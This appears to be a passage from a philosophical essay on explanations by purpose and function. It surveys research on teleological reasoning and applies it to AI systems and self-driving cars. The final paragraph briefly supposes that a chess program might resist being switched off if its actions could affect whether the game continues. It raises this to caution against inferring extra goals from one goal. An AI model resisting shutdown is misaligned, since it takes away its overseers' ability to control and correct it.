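An agent's goal provides a standard of success that its weights do not include, and on most accounts so does a part's function. Kim's causal exclusion argument doesn't apply here, because a standard is not a second cause of behavior alongside the weights.

Standards also affect what people want explained. One of List's examples is the question of why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction, which people ask because cars are supposed to stop there. Someone's intentions, a rule or a history of selection must really set such a standard. Finding it useful to describe the car as having a purpose is not enough. The car's purpose can, however, come from people.

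Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, accepts Nagel's translation but argues that "the function of gills is respiration" also implies that fish have gills *because* gills serve for respiration. Ayala considers such explanations indispensable in biology for this reason. The statement adds a history of selection, which a complete description of a living fish would leave out, just as a list of an agent's weights leaves out what training rewarded. This kind of explanation is still causal, and it requires that the selection actually happened.

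Asking about a function can also help researchers find a mechanism. Tugby describes how biologists in the 1960s investigated what the thymus, a gland in the chest, does for an animal. Their work led to the discovery of the immune cells now called T cells and contributed to research on cancer, autoimmune diseases and organ transplants. Similarly, when a donkey curls its upper lip as if laughing, it exposes an organ that senses chemical signals in the air. Someone who asks what the movement is for has a reason to look for such an organ.

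A hypothesis about a part's function can help researchers understand a mechanism even if the hypothesis is false. For example, a researcher who expects an attention head to copy names and finds that it suppresses them has learned something about how the head works. The success of functional thinking in research is therefore not good evidence that parts have purposes.

### How people use explanations by purpose

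People often find explanations by purpose satisfying even when there is no purpose. In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (1999), the psychologist Deborah Kelemen asked schoolchildren and adults to choose between explanations of natural things. Adults generally preferred to explain pointy rocks by a physical process, such as material piling up over time. Children often preferred the explanation that the rocks were pointy so that animals wouldn't sit on them, or so that animals could scratch themselves.

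Adults keep some of this tendency. In *The Human Function Compunction*, Kelemen and Rosset (2009) asked undergraduates to judge whether explanations were correct, giving some of them only about three seconds for each. Those under time pressure accepted more false explanations by purpose, such as that the sun gives off heat because warmth nurtures life. They did not accept more false physical explanations, such as that hills form because floodwater freezes, so they were not simply making more mistakes of every kind. In *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) found that time pressure also made scientists more likely to accept false explanations by purpose.

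People can be more selective about functional explanations when they have time to think. *Functional Explanation and the Function of Explanation* (Lombrozo and Carey, 2006) reports five experiments on when people accept such explanations. Participants accepted them only when the function had helped bring about the thing being explained, much as Wright's formula requires. Some also required the process to follow a predictable pattern. Lombrozo and Carey suggest that people look for explanations they can apply to new cases.

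In *Explanation and Inference*, Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014) tested whether the way people explain a feature affects where else they expect to find it. They described features of unfamiliar species and artifacts, and told every participant both what produced each feature and what it was for. When people explained a feature by its function, they were more likely to expect it in other things with that function. The effect also appeared when the experimenters supplied the explanation, which suggests that the kind of explanation influenced the generalisation. Generalising from function could mislead people about AI, because two chatbots that do the same job may work quite differently inside and fail on different questions.

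People are less ready to explain robots by what the robots want. Marchesi and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 people photographs of a humanoid robot in fictional scenes. Participants moved a slider between a mechanical description (0) and one that mentioned mental states (100), and the average was about 41. De Graaf and Malle (2019), in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, found that people used the same kinds of explanation for the same behaviour in robots and in people, but at somewhat different rates. Such studies measure what people attribute to robots, which is poor evidence of whether the robots have goals.

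### When a goal explanation misleads

A goal explanation is empty if it would fit whatever the system did. "It was trying to help" fits a chatbot that answers a question, refuses to answer it or invents a reference. One can check whether an explanation is empty by asking which behaviour would have counted against it. "It was trying to reach the coin" is not empty, because running past a coin the agent could easily have reached would be evidence against it.

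A goal explanation may be true but unsuited to its purpose. A self-driving car that failed to stop at a junction may have been trying to reach its passenger's destination. But it has the same goal on journeys when it does stop, so the goal doesn't explain why it failed to stop this time. The cause may be a dirty camera or a sign that its software misread, and an engineer who considers only the goal will not find it.

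Attributing one goal to a system can also mislead people into attributing others. A person determined to win a chess game might try to stop someone from ending it early, but a chess program won't necessarily resist being switched off. It might resist if it could affect whether the game continues and chose its actions for their effect on winning, but a program that only compares moves on the board meets neither condition.
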